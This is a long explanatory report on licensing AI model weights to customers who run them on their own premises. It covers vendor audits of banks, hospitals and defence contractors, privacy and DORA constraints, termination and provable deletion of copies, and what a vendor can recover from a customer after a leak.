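But a vendor's auditor also has an incentive to please its client. A firm that hopes for more work from Mistral AI has a reason to find breaches, and Mistral AI has a reason to prefer such a firm, because the customer pays for the audit when the findings indicate a breach. Nike alleged this kind of bias when it complained that Quest's scripts counted too many users. The Gujarat trial did not test auditors who worked for the accusing side, but if auditors paid by the plant could underreport pollution, those paid by a vendor could plausibly overreport breaches.

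A fairer clause would borrow most of the Gujarat design. The vendor and the bank could agree on a list of qualified firms when they sign, and have an outside body draw one by lot for each audit. The firm would receive the same fee whatever it found, and another firm would recheck a fifth of its findings. A customer in serious breach could still pay a penalty, but into a fund for later audits, so that the vendor wouldn't profit from a bad result.

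A vendor with only a few on-premises customers could hardly run such a lottery alone. The trial had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year, and presumably few firms understand both bank security and model weights. Several vendors could share a list of firms. A bank may also dislike explaining its systems to a new firm every year, and Duflo and colleagues accept that longer assignments may work better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. A firm drawn by lot could stay for three years, provided the bank couldn't dismiss it for an unwelcome report.

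The extra cost in Gujarat was modest. The average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, or about $420, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the whole cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant, including the plants' own spending on cleaner equipment. They estimated the benefits at $7,300. The amounts don't transfer to banks, but the comparison is a reason not to buy the cheapest audit.

### Why a poor audit may still be worth having

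The audits in the new arrangement were still far from perfect. For particles in the air, 39% of the auditors' readings sat in the suspicious band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. The plants nevertheless polluted less, and they hadn't cut pollution only for the day of the inspection, because the researchers measured it about six months after the last audit visits.

Something similar could happen with weights, because a missing control is much easier to catch than a theft. Copying the file takes minutes, but an administrator account that should have closed in March may still be open when the auditor arrives in June, and the bank knows the auditor could find it. With the earlier figures of a 10% yearly chance of copying and a 12% chance of catching it, auditors across 100 banks would discover about one theft a year, after the file had gone. If the prospect of an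 audit led the banks to fix enough controls to lower the chance of copying from 10% to 7%, there would be three fewer thefts a year. The 7% is illustrative, not a finding from Gujarat, but even a modest effect on behaviour would be worth more than the detection.

The card industry's record is compatible with this. Organisations that expect a yearly assessment have about 95% of their controls in place when Verizon checks between assessments. But without a comparison group of similar organisations that expect no assessment, we can't tell how much of that compliance is due to the audits.

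Customers may prepare only for the visit. Verizon describes organisations that attend to their controls at the end of the yearly cycle to get a clean result. A customer that did this would give a thief most of the year to steal the weights. A clean report might then do harm by reassuring the vendor. The auditor can limit this risk by checking when the customer made each change, as with the access list at the bank.

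## What can a vendor's auditor see inside a bank, a hospital or a defence contractor?

Most of the records a custody auditor needs, such as lists of user accounts and logs of who read the weights file, contain nothing that a bank, hospital or defence contractor has to keep secret. But the customer often keeps these records on the same systems as client payments, patient diagnoses or government plans. An auditor who searches those systems for stray copies of the weights may see that information too.

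| Record | What the auditor could find | What else it may show |
|---|---|---|
| Log of who read the file of weights | Copying | Staff names |
| List of accounts | People who should no longer have access | Staff names, sometimes the names of confidential projects |
| Backup catalogue | Forgotten or deleted copies | File names, which may include clients' or patients' names |
| Network records | Large transfers | The customer's other sites and its business partners |
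| Prompts and answers | Use of the model to train a rival model | Almost anything that staff typed |

Prompts are the most sensitive of these records and the least useful for finding a copied file. They matter mainly when the vendor suspects that the customer has trained another model on the answers, and even then the auditor can start with the number of requests from each account. That count would justify a closer look at an account that sent 200,000 questions in a weekend, but not at a nurse's account that sent 30.

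Mistral AI's terms for customer infrastructure give the auditor access to the customer's "premises and computer systems", with no exception for information the customer cannot legally disclose. A court would be unlikely to make a hospital break the law to satisfy a licence. The hospital's lawyer would still want a written exception, because without one Mistral AI could treat a refusal as a breach.

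### Banks

A bank owes its clients confidentiality, and prompts will contain clients' names when staff use the model to answer complaints or assess loans. The bank can solve most of this problem by giving the auditor only some fields of each log entry. The time, account, machine, file name and number of bytes are enough to show, for example, that an administrator read the whole 35 GB weights file at two in the morning.

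US bank regulators treat their examination reports and ratings as confidential supervisory information, which a bank generally may not show to outsiders without permission. An auditor who asks for every recent review of a server's security could be asking for such a report without knowing it. Asking for the server's settings and logs is safer, because the bank keeps those for its own purposes and can generally show them, whatever an examiner thought of them.

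Banks are more used to auditing their suppliers than to being audited by them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how financial firms manage risks from information and communication technology. If a technology supplier supports a "critical or important" function, its contract must give the bank, anyone the bank appoints and the bank's regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" over the supplier. DORA's articles on supplier contracts give the supplier no matching right over the bank. The US banking regulators' 2023 joint guidance on third-party relationships also discusses audits from the bank's side. A vendor's right to enter a bank therefore comes only from the licence.

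Regulators took some time to indicate whether DORA covers a model that the bank runs itself. DORA applies to "ICT services", which it defines as digital and data services provided "through ICT systems" and "on an ongoing basis" (quoted in CMS's *EU’s final ITS version extends the scope of ICT services*). A vendor could argue that it delivers a file, and that the bank then provides the service to itself.

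In April 2024, someone asked the European Banking Authority almost exactly this question about software that a financial firm licenses for use on its own premises. The authority rejected the question three months later because another answer was forthcoming. The European Commission wrote that answer, and the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published it as *DORA030*. *DORA030* explains that the definition is intentionally broad and that each firm must assess its own services, but it doesn't mention software on the customer's premises.

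A better clue came in December 2024, when the European Commission (2024) published the templates for the register of ICT contracts that every financial firm must keep. One of the 19 types of service listed is software licensing, described as "Provision of software run on premises". The law firm CMS reads this as covering even a simple licence without support, which it finds surprisingly broad. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, takes a similarly broad view in its *Q&A DORA register of information* (2026), which tells firms to register all contracts with ICT suppliers, including advertising platforms.

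An on-premises model licence is therefore probably a regulated supplier arrangement in the EU. A vendor could object that a reporting template can't widen the scope of the law it implements, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this. But a bank that has to file the register every year is unlikely to agree with the vendor.

Every ICT contract must oblige the supplier, in this case the model vendor, to cooperate fully with the bank's regulators. If the model supports a critical function, the vendor must also help with any threat-led penetration tests (simulations of real attacks) the bank has to run. A Mistral AI customer that needed such tests would have to negotiate an exception to the ban in the partner-served terms. German banks have a further reason to ask for one because, according to JD Supra's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*, Germany's financial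 regulator expects firms to test AI systems in the same way as their other systems.

Two of DORA's provisions would be useful in a licence even though they were written for audits of suppliers. The first lets a bank and its supplier agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients. A bank could ask for the same treatment when a vendor's inspection would affect the bank's clients. The second requires EU authorities to give reasonable notice before inspecting suppliers they have designated as critical (AFM counts 19 on the first list, from November 2025), unless there is an emergency or notice would make the inspection ineffective. A vendor could ask for the same exception when it suspects a leak. The bank would reasonably want an outsider to confirm the suspicion first, because a vendor has none of a regulator's public duties.

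The auditor could choose which machines to search and watch while the bank's staff run the search program. The program would report only files that match the model, so nobody from outside would need to open a client's records. Having the bank search itself is a weakness, but the auditor can reduce it by choosing the machines on the day and planting a decoy file on one of them to check that the search finds it.

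### Hospitals

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, restricts what a hospital may do with information that links an identifiable person to their health or care. A hospital's prompts are full of such information. Signing the usual privacy contract may not allow a vendor to read them, because that contract is meant for a different situation.

HIPAA calls an outside company that handles patient information on a hospital's behalf a business associate. In *Is a software vendor a business associate of a covered entity?*, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains that a vendor that sells or provides software without having access to patient information is not a business associate. A vendor that needs access to provide its service, such as looking at patient records to fix a fault, is one, and the hospital must sign a business associate agreement with it.

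A vendor that audits a hospital is checking that nobody has copied the vendor's property, not fixing the hospital's software. Signing an agreement doesn't change whom the audit benefits, and the regulation reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* doesn't let such an agreement authorise uses that would violate the privacy rule. The vendor would need some other permission in HIPAA, and none fits well. The hospital might argue that proving compliance with a licence is part of its own operations, for which the law allows some disclosures. That argument isn't hopeless, but few hospital lawyers would want to test it with patients' records. If the argument failed, the audit itself could be a privacy breach that the hospital had to report.

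The simplest answer is to keep patient information out of the audit. Redacting names from prompts sounds like a reasonable way to do this, but the volume defeats it. Take a hospital where 2,000 staff each send 20 prompts a day, every prompt names a patient, and the redaction software misses one name in a thousand:

2,000 × 20 × 365 ÷ 1,000 = 14,600 exposed names a year

The hospital should delete the whole column of text instead, leaving the time, the account and the length of each prompt. The deleted text would not help the auditor find a copied file. Backup catalogues need similar care because staff put patients' names in file names. The hospital can filter the list by size first, which removes most documents because few are as large as a model, but the biggest medical scans and the hospital's own databases will remain.

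Sometimes an auditor will need to see more than this, for example when a suspicious file turns up on a server full of scans. An independent firm can then work for the hospital as its business associate, inspect the server, and tell the vendor only whether the file contains the model. Mistral AI's partner-served terms provide part of this arrangement, because they require an outside auditor "bound by professional confidentiality". But a duty of confidentiality doesn't itself give the auditor permission to see patient information, so if the auditor works only for Mistral AI, the hospital still has no clear right to show it that information.

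The Gujarat results are evidence against letting the hospital choose and pay the firm. The hospital could do neither and still sign the privacy agreement with a firm that an outside body drew by lot. It would then control how the firm handles patient information without having a say in the firm's findings.

If a hospital has trained the model further on its own records, the customised weights may contain patient information, because language models can memorise parts of their training data. An auditor who took the weights away to compare them with the vendor's original might be taking patient records too. The comparison should happen on the hospital's machines, and only the result should leave the building. The vendor may object to bringing its unmarked original, or its secret list of watermarked weights, into the building of a customer it suspects. Both might accept a locked-down computer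 that the auditor brings in and the hospital wipes afterwards while the auditor watches.

Before signing, a vendor can look up a hospital's record on patient data, because HHS publishes breaches that affect 500 people or more. The list is a reasonable guide to which hospitals have struggled with security, but it wouldn't include a theft of only the vendor's weights. If the file contained no patient information, the hospital would have nothing to report to HHS.

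### Defence contractors

A US defence contractor may have to refuse entry to a vendor's auditor. A company needs a facility clearance from the government before it can hold classified information, and a visitor who will see any of it needs a personal clearance and a reason connected with the government's work. A vendor's wish to protect its property isn't obviously such a reason. An auditor also needs a sponsor to obtain a clearance, and the process can take months, so Mistral AI's auditor could still be waiting long after the ten business days' notice has expired.

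The own staff of a French vendor such as Mistral AI, or a Canadian one such as Cohere, would also need more approvals than an American visitor. Their nationality matters even on the contractor's ordinary office network, because showing controlled technical drawings to a foreign visitor can count as an export under US law, even if the drawings never leave the room.

The vendor and the contractor should therefore agree on a cleared auditor when they sign the licence. That auditor can get to the machine but still can't freely report what they find. The contractor has to review anything that leaves a classified network, in case it contains classified information, and a reviewer given several gigabytes of system logs will probably refuse or take months.

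A short report in a fixed format is much easier to clear for release. It could list the number of copies, the hash of each file, the accounts with access and each time a file was read in full. A reviewer could check a year of these readings in an afternoon (416 lines in the earlier example of weekly restarts). The reviewer could also replace each name with a number, and the contractor would keep the list matching numbers to names. The vendor would learn that administrator 7 read the file on a day when no server restarted, but not who administrator 7 is or what the server is for, which it doesn't need to know at that stage.

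The rules that keep the auditor out of a classified area also help to prevent anyone from removing the weights. Staff usually have to leave phones and personal storage devices outside, and they normally can't take home a disk that has been in a classified machine, so the bank's engineer would find it very difficult to take a model home from here.

Government cybersecurity rules may not cover all of a defence contractor's business. The US Department of Defense's certification programme, CMMC, checks how contractors protect the government's unclassified information, including information they create for the government. The weights of a commercial model that a contractor licenses for its own use don't count as such information merely because they are valuable and confidential.

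If a defence contractor runs the model on a server that handles government information, the controls on that server also protect the weights. But the contractor could copy the model to a test server that handles no government information without breaking the government's rules, and those controls would no longer protect the copy. The licence therefore has to require the same controls wherever the weights are, or name the protected servers as the only permitted location.

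### The customer's case against intrusive audits

Customers have stronger grounds than inconvenience for objecting to a full inspection, because it could expose information about people who never agreed to the licence. A hospital patient, for example, has no interest in whether the hospital's supplier can trace its software, and the hospital can't waive the patient's privacy in exchange for a discount.

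A thorough audit also creates a security risk, because the auditor leaves with a list of the customer's machines, administrators, network connections and weak points, which is roughly what an attacker would want. The customer has to trust both the auditor's security and the vendor's. Under Mistral AI's partner-served terms, the cap on liability doesn't apply to either side's breaches of confidentiality, so Mistral AI could owe a customer a great deal if it leaked what an audit had found. That gives Mistral AI a reason to be careful, though compensation wouldn't make the leaked information secret again.

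Allowing one vendor's audit may also breach the customer's contract with another. A bank might, for example, keep a Mistral AI model and a Cohere model on the same server. Mistral AI's partner-served terms limit who may see its confidential information, and Cohere's auditor is not on that list. The bank could therefore have to refuse Cohere's inspection of the server to keep its promise to Mistral AI. Because the vendors are competitors, neither is likely to waive its rights willingly.

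Customers can also point out that vendors accept much less scrutiny when the roles are reversed. According to ConductAtlas' *On-Site Audit Rights and Cost Allocation*, a business customer that wants to check on site how Mistral AI processes its data must give 90 days' notice, agree on an independent auditor with Mistral AI and pay all the costs. When Mistral AI audits a customer under its customer-infrastructure terms, it usually pays too, but it needs to give only ten business days' notice and can choose the auditor alone. The difference is partly justified, because a vendor with hundreds of customers could face an audit every day, while a bank has only a few model suppliers. But that doesn't explain why the customer should have no say in choosing the auditor. For a critical function, DORA probably wouldn't let a contract restrict a bank's audit of its supplier as tightly as Mistral AI's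 terms do.

The customer's best argument may be that the vendor gains so little from the intrusion. In the earlier example, a clean yearly audit barely lowered the vendor's estimate of the chance of copying. A hospital could fairly ask why it should open its systems to an outsider for so small a benefit. The vendor also chose to sell a copy to an organisation it knew had secrets to keep, when it could have kept the model on its own machines or had a cloud company run it inside the customer's building.

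These arguments are convincing against an auditor who wants to read prompts, copy whole disks or wander through the building, but much weaker against one who wants to count copies and check old accounts. The auditor can do both without seeing a client's name, and, as in Gujarat, the prospect of inspection may improve the customer's behaviour. A customer that refuses even this is asking the vendor to trust it entirely with a file that the vendor can never get back.

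### What a certificate may leave out

Customers often offer a document instead of a visit. It may be their own signed statement, an ISO 27001 security certificate, or a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how a company protects the systems it uses to serve its own customers. Any of these can be accurate and up to date even if nobody has looked at the weights.

EU rules on how banks judge their suppliers contain a good test for when to accept certificates and audit reports. Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* lets a bank use these documents from a supplier for critical functions only if it makes sure that they cover the systems and controls it cares about, that they aren't obsolete, and that someone tested whether the controls work in practice. The bank must also have the right to ask for changes to what the documents cover and to carry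 out its own audit, and it may not rely solely on the documents over time. A vendor could write the same conditions into its licence, and a bank would find it awkward to call them unreasonable because it must apply them to its own suppliers.

Many certificates would not cover the systems that run the model. A bank's ISO 27001 certificate might cover its payment systems in Frankfurt while the model runs in a research laboratory in Dublin. SOC 2 reports are even less likely to help, because they are designed for companies that provide services to others. If a bank has one, it probably covers a service the bank sells, such as payment processing for smaller banks, not a model that only its own staff use.

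Even if the certificate covers the right data centre, the assessor may not have examined the right machines. Suppose an assessor tests 25 of a bank's 1,000 servers, chosen at random, and eight of the 1,000 run the model. The chance that the assessor tested at least one of the eight is about 18%:

1 − 0.975^8 ≈ 18%

The vendor can improve on this cheaply by asking the customer to add the model's servers to the systems that the assessor must test every year. The assessor will be on site anyway and already has permission to enter, which matters most at a hospital or a classified site.

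| Substitute | Are the weights within what was examined? | What the vendor should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own statement | Only if the person who signs has looked | The number of copies, their locations and the date of the search |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Only if it covers the site and the servers | The scope of the certificate, and tests of the model's servers |
| SOC 2 report | Often not, because it covers services to others | The description of the system, and the period the tests covered |
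| Cleared or independent auditor | Yes, if the vendor and the customer agree on the task in advance | A short report in a fixed format |

The customer's own statement is the weakest evidence in the table but also the least intrusive, and its wording makes a large difference. An executive can sign "we comply with the licence" without checking anything. Before signing a statement that there are three copies on three named servers, that five people can open them and that the logs go back a year, the executive has to send somebody to check, and that person might find another copy on the engineer's laptop.

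Several vendors could also share an auditor, much as the EU rules let banks that use the same supplier organise one joint audit of it. A bank with models from three vendors would then receive one visit a year instead of three. The auditor would owe confidentiality to all three vendors and tell each only about its own model, so the bank could satisfy one vendor without breaking its promise to another. Each vendor would have to consent in its licence, and none of the published audit clauses from Mistral AI and Cohere provides for a shared auditor.

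## How does a licence end, and can deletion be proved?

A licence can end because its term expires, one side terminates it, or another contract it depends on ends. The customer then has to delete the weights, usually within days. The customer can give good evidence that it erased a particular copy on a particular disk, but it can't prove that no other copy exists, for the same reason that an auditor can't.

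| | Cohere | Mistral AI, through a partner | OpenAI, Licensed Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct a material breach | 14 calendar days | 30 days | None, because OpenAI can end the licence by written notice |
| Endings without a breach | The client's subscription ends, or the client becomes insolvent | Either of the partner's contracts ends, with the customer or with Mistral AI | The term ends |
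| Grounds for suspension | Breach of the use restrictions, unauthorised or illegal use, export law | Any breach, unpaid fees, legal need, risk of harm | None in this section |
| Deadline for deletion | Five calendar days | Seven days | None stated |
| Copies to delete | Products in the client's environment | All copies on the customer's infrastructure, including customised versions | All copies |
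| Certificate of deletion | If Cohere asks | Always | None |

OpenAI's section may not cover weights. Mistral AI's terms for customer infrastructure have no termination clause, so a customer that buys directly from the company has to look for one in its main agreement.

Under the partner-served terms, a bank can lose its licence without doing anything wrong. If Mistral AI and the reseller end their own contract, the bank's licence ends automatically and the seven days begin. Mistral AI gives at least six months' notice when it discontinues a product, but the terms don't require any notice when the reseller's contract ends.

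If Mistral AI discontinues a model, a customer that still licenses another of its models could apparently keep the discontinued model's weights, because the duty to delete starts when the terms end. Mistral AI can also withdraw a model with systemic risk if it reasonably decides that the risk has become unacceptable. It must then try to supply an alternative, but the withdrawal clause doesn't require deletion either.

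Cohere's right to terminate when a client becomes insolvent makes sense, because a failing company may stop paying its security staff. But deletion may be difficult by then, because the engineers who know where the copies of the weights are may have left, and a liquidator's job is to sell the servers. Insolvency law in some countries also restricts this kind of termination.

### Curing a breach that nobody can undo

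A cure period is the time a party has to correct a breach before the other side may terminate. It works well when a bank's engineer has put a copy of the model on a laptop, provided nobody else has copied the file. The bank deletes the copy, prevents further copies and keeps its licence.

A cure period of 14 or 30 days doesn't help recover a file that has leaked publicly. The vendor would argue that such a breach can't be cured, so it can terminate once the period ends. The customer would argue that it cured the breach by fixing the security gap that allowed the leak. Cohere's wording, which requires the client to "correct such breach", leaves room for the customer's argument. A vendor could avoid this dispute by reserving the right to terminate immediately if anyone discloses the weights without permission.

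Mistral AI may "suspend or terminate" access for any breach, under a clause with no cure period. A customer would object that this makes the usual 30-day cure period meaningless. Cohere's power to suspend is narrower, covering breaches of the use restrictions and unauthorised use by the client. If a hacker stole the weights through the client's poor security, Cohere might have to rely on the slower termination process.

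After a public leak, quickly taking away the bank's copy protects very little, because strangers can already download the same version. The vendor can still protect the next version by withholding it. Speed matters more when the vendor finds very poor security but no leak. In that case, the contract could require the customer to take the model offline during the cure period.

Immediate deletion can also destroy evidence. If Cohere terminates on Monday and the client wipes its servers by Saturday, it may erase the records showing who copied the file. The vendor should have an independent firm copy the logs and disks before the deletion period starts.

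### Suspending a model that the vendor can't reach

When a vendor runs the model itself, it can suspend a customer by disabling their account. Mistral AI's partner-served terms state that the company has no access to the infrastructure, so if the model runs on the customer's premises, Mistral can only write to the customer and ask them to stop using it. Cohere can require the reseller to suspend access, but a reseller that installed the software and left may also be unable to cut it off.

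On a disconnected network, the vendor could use a licence key that expires. The software stops working unless somebody brings in a new key, and the vendor suspends the customer by not issuing one. If keys last 90 days and the vendor decides to suspend on a random day, the model keeps running for another 45 days on average:

90 days ÷ 2 = 45 days

Weekly keys cut this to three and a half days, but a missed courier delivery could then stop a hospital's model. Cohere's agreement lets it build in measures against unauthorised use, which could include such a key, though the agreement doesn't describe one.

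An expiring key locks only the vendor's software. An administrator who can read the weights can load them into other software, and may be able to keep a simple key working past its expiry date by setting the computer's clock back. Encrypting the weights and keeping the decryption key in a separate device would be safer, if the device had its own clock.

### One delivery, 64 copies

Suppose a bank has licensed a 140 GB model for two years. Its model registry, the store from which its servers fetch models, contains the original, a compressed version and a version that the bank fine-tuned. Eight servers each have one copy. A disaster-recovery site, which takes over if the main data centre fails, duplicates everything. The bank also backs up the main registry to tape, keeping each monthly set for a year and each yearly set for seven years. If all three versions existed from the start, the bank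 has 64 copies when the licence ends:

(3 + 8) × 2 = 22 copies on live systems

3 × (12 + 2) = 42 copies on tape

22 + 42 = 64

That is without counting laptops or snapshots, which are saved states of a disk that let engineers undo a mistake.

| Place | How the bank finds the copy | How it erases the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | The registry's list of models and versions | Delete the entries, then erase the storage underneath |
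| Servers | Deployment records and a search for large files | Shut the machine down to empty its memory, then erase the disk |
| Snapshots | The storage system's list, from the delivery date onwards | Delete each one, or wait if the bank has locked it against ransomware |
| Disaster-recovery site | A separate search, because the two sites may have fallen out of step | The same methods as at the main site |
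| Backup tapes | The backup catalogue | Copy the other files to a new tape and destroy the old one |
| Fine-tuned versions | Training records, and a comparison with the original weights | The same methods as for the original |
| Failed disks | Repair and return records | Erase or destroy the disk before it leaves the building |

The usual reference for erasing storage is SP 800-88, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the July 2025 draft of its second revision, describes three levels of erasure. "Clear" overwrites data so that ordinary tools can't recover it, "purge" prevents recovery even by an advanced laboratory but may leave the device usable, and "destroy" prevents such recovery and also ruins the device. The final edition (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) followed in September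 and replaced a version from 2014.

Deleting a file usually removes it from the disk's index but leaves the data in place. Overwriting is better but can miss parts of a modern drive. The draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, only 900 GB of which the user can reach. The other 124 GB could contain the whole 35 GB compressed model, though scattered fragments are more likely.

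The commands that properly purge a drive tend to work on the whole drive, so a bank can't use them on a storage system that also contains its loan records. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that partial erasure is hard to verify because data may have spilled into other areas. They suggest cryptographic erase as one way around this. If the bank encrypts the weights with a key used for nothing else, it can destroy that key in a fraction of a second and leave only unreadable data.

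This works only if the bank encrypted the weights before storing them and can destroy every copy of the key, including any in a backup. The bank therefore has to plan the deletion before the vendor delivers the file. According to NIST's notice for the final edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* now clarifies when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the storage device.

A vendor could make this easier by delivering the weights already encrypted. The bank's backup software would then copy only the encrypted file, and destroying one key would make every such copy unusable, including forgotten ones. The compressed version would survive, because the engineer had to decrypt the weights to make it. It would need to be encrypted separately, with its own key.

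Without encryption, the tapes are the hardest part of deletion. The bank may be legally required to keep other records on the same tape, and it would have to rewrite 14 sets in five or seven days. If it did nothing, the newest yearly set could last almost seven years, while the vendor's audit right would lapse after one year.

### Which copies the clauses miss

The Mistral AI clause covers copies "on Your Infrastructure". That may exclude copies on the bank's tapes in a storage company's vault or on an engineer's own laptop. The duty of confidentiality would still protect those copies, but it has no seven-day deadline.

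Cohere's client must "remove from or delete" the products from its environment. Read literally, this might let the client keep the file on a disconnected disk. The confidentiality clause rules this out by requiring the client to destroy, return or delete what it holds, including reproductions, but again sets no deadline. OpenAI's rule requires the customer to permanently delete the materials "and all copies thereof", which covers more than either Cohere clause.

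Only Mistral AI mentions customised models. Cohere forbids its clients to modify the products. A client that fine-tuned a Cohere model anyway could argue that the result is no longer a Cohere product, but the ban on disclosing or keeping "extracts" would probably defeat that argument.

Mistral AI's customer has to destroy the fine-tuned model but may be able to keep part of its work. Engineers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small file of adjustments to the original weights. The customer owns the developments it makes to customise a model, and these plausibly include an adapter. Mistral AI loses little by letting the customer keep the adapter, because it is of little use without the original model. A hospital that retrained all the weights would have nothing comparable to keep except its training data.

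### What a signed certificate adds

Mistral AI's customer must certify within seven days that it has destroyed the weights, while Cohere's must do so only if Cohere asks. If Cohere asks months later, the person who erased the disks may no longer work for the customer.

If the customer fails to provide a required deletion certificate, the vendor can prove that breach quickly, without inspecting the customer's premises. A false certificate may be a misrepresentation, and Mistral AI's terms don't limit either side's liability for fraud. To prove fraud, the vendor would generally have to show that the signer knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. An administrator who honestly forgot about backup tapes would not have committed fraud, but the customer would still have breached its duty to destroy them.

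Neither company sets out what the certificate must contain, so one sentence from an executive would probably be enough. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each device that records the serial number, the method, the tool and its version, how the result was checked, and the name and signature of the person who checked it. They treat the location of backups as optional, but a vendor of model weights should require it, since 42 of the bank's 64 copies are on tape.

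The NIST draft also distinguishes two checks that are easy to confuse in a certificate. Verification confirms that the erasing tool finished without errors. Validation determines whether the data is gone, which also depends on whether the method suited the device and covered enough of it. An administrator could verify that one server was erased without errors but miss other servers that hold the weights.

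Even a detailed certificate covers only the devices it lists. The guide assumes the organisation already knows where its sensitive data is, and the draft warns that, if tracking has failed, the records show only that someone erased particular devices. A certificate could also be accurate even if someone had copied the model before the bank deleted it.

The vendor keeps its audit rights for a year after termination, so it can test the certificate. An auditor can compare the certificate with the delivery records, the backup catalogue and the list of servers, and ask to see a device named in it. Deleted copies can also come back. If the bank restores old backups every November to rehearse its disaster recovery, a model it honestly deleted in June may reappear on a server.

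Mistral AI can audit at most once a year, so it has to choose between auditing early, while the logs still exist, and auditing later, when it could find a restored copy. It could avoid this choice by having an outsider witness the deletion in June and saving the audit for December.

### When the bank can't stop in seven days

The vendor wants the weights gone quickly, because every extra day gives someone another chance to copy them. With the earlier assumption of a 10% chance of copying a year, another six months adds about five percentage points:

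10% × 180 ÷ 365 ≈ 4.9%

A customer may need months to replace a model before deleting it. If a bank takes 90 days to test a replacement but has to delete the old model within seven, it has no approved model for 83 days.

EU law favours the bank here. DORA's chapter on suppliers, reproduced online as *Managing of ICT third-party risk*, requires contracts for technology services to include termination rights and minimum notice periods. For a critical or important function, the contract must also provide a "mandatory adequate transition period", during which the supplier continues the service while the bank moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house. The bank must identify alternatives in advance, have a documented and tested exit plan, and be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients.

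Automatic termination followed by seven days to delete the model is hard to reconcile with this requirement. A bank that used such a model for a critical function would need Mistral AI to agree to different arrangements in writing, which the partner-served terms allow. DORA has no exception for a supplier that terminates because the bank broke the contract, though a shorter period might be "adequate" in that case.

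As with DORA's audit rules, there is some doubt about whether the duty to plan an exit covers a model that the bank runs itself. In December 2023, someone asked ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, whether the duty applies to off-the-shelf software that supports a critical function. ESMA's *Software companies* (2023) lists the question as rejected. Given the register templates, a careful bank should assume that the duty applies.

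The law sets no number of days. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, relaying advice from the company Copla, describes the practical test as whether the bank can leave without the function being down for longer than the bank can tolerate. A bank can immediately stop using a model that drafts internal memos, but it may have to keep running one that screens payments for fraud until the replacement works.

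DORA covers financial firms, so a hospital has to negotiate its own transition period. It has a good case for one, since staff who have relied on a model for two years may need weeks to return to the old way of working.

A transition period is less of a burden on a vendor when the model runs on the customer's premises than when the vendor hosts it, because the customer already has the machines and the weights file. The vendor mainly has to let the customer keep using them. The risk is that the customer holds the weights for longer, and the length of the period could depend on why the licence ended.

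| Reason for ending | Possible transition | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The term ends or the reseller drops out | Six months | Normal fees and the same security duties |
| The customer has poor security, but nothing has leaked | 90 days | No new versions, and the model runs only on named servers |
| An outsider stole the weights | 90 days | The same, with an independent check that the customer has closed the hole |
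| The customer's managers sold the weights | 30 days | An outside operator takes control of the machines |

The periods are examples, and a bank's regulator might want longer ones. In the last case, the vendor would reasonably refuse to leave the seller in charge, but the bank's clients or the hospital's patients did nothing wrong. The customer could also use the vendor's hosted version, if the law lets its data leave its premises, or switch to a model with published weights that it has already tested.

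The period for deletion should start when the transition ends. The customer should have seven days to delete the weights from live systems, and should provide a dated list of any tapes that have to be destroyed later. The audit right should run for a year after the customer destroys the last tape on that list.

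## What can the vendor recover from a customer that leaks a model?

Deleting the customer's copy doesn't recover a model that has already leaked, so the vendor's main claim against the customer is for money. The vendor has to show that the customer broke a term of the licence, that the leaked file came from that customer, that the breach caused a loss the customer could have foreseen, and how large the loss was. No court seems to have ruled on such a claim over closed weights, so both sides would have to argue from ordinary contract law. If a leak costs the vendor €200 million, a customer that pays €2 million a year could owe the whole sum, one year's fee or nothing, depending on small differences in the licence's wording.

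### Did the customer break a promise?

Suppose hackers steal the weights from a bank through a previously unknown flaw in its email software. The bank had restricted access to them, encrypted its disks and installed every update on time. If it promised to keep the weights secret whatever happened, it has broken its promise. If it promised only to take reasonable care, it has probably kept its promise and owes the vendor nothing.

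French law calls a promise to prevent leaks an *obligation de résultat* (a duty to achieve a result) and a promise to take care an *obligation de moyens* (a duty to use suitable means). Under a duty of result, the vendor only has to show that the weights got out, and the customer is liable unless it proves that an outside event beyond its control caused the leak. Under a duty of means, the vendor has to prove that the customer was careless. English and American courts make a similar distinction based on the wording of the contract.

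OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 requires only care, because the customer must take "reasonable measures" to protect confidential information. Mistral AI's partner-served clause could be read as requiring either care or a guaranteed result. The customer must "ensure" the confidentiality of the weights "by implementing" measures at least as strict as those it uses for similar information of its own. Mistral AI would argue that "ensure" promises a result. A customer that had implemented such measures would reply that the clause requires nothing more. The customer's reading seems better, because the general confidentiality clause also requires only due care.

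Mistral AI's older *Terms of service* for customers of cloud companies made a breach easier to prove. A customer with access to the weights had to restrict them to authorised employees, give each of them a unique identifier, monitor access and keep every copy on the cloud company's infrastructure. An engineer who took the model home on a laptop would have broken the last rule.

A hacked customer might also claim force majeure, which excuses a party when events beyond its control stop it from performing. Mistral AI's partner-served terms excuse any failure caused by "unforeseen events", but a customer could hardly call a hack unforeseen when the licence has a clause on security incidents. Cohere's clause excuses only "delays", so it probably wouldn't cover a leak.

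The result may be different if an employee leaks the model, as happened with miqu. OpenAI's agreement makes the customer responsible for confidentiality breaches by its employees, contractors and agents. A careful customer could therefore be liable if an employee uploaded the file, even though it might owe nothing after a hack.

### Did the breach cause the loss?

A watermark can identify the customer's copy, but the customer may argue that someone at the vendor leaked it before delivery. Under its older terms, Mistral AI addressed this objection by promising to destroy its own copy of the marked model after delivery, which made the customer the "sole holder". After a leak, an independent expert paid by Mistral AI would try to trace the file. If the expert traced it to the customer, Mistral AI had to send the customer the report and could end the contract immediately and seek compensation.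 The current partner-served terms mention watermarking but neither the expert nor the promise to destroy the vendor's copy, so a customer should ask for both.

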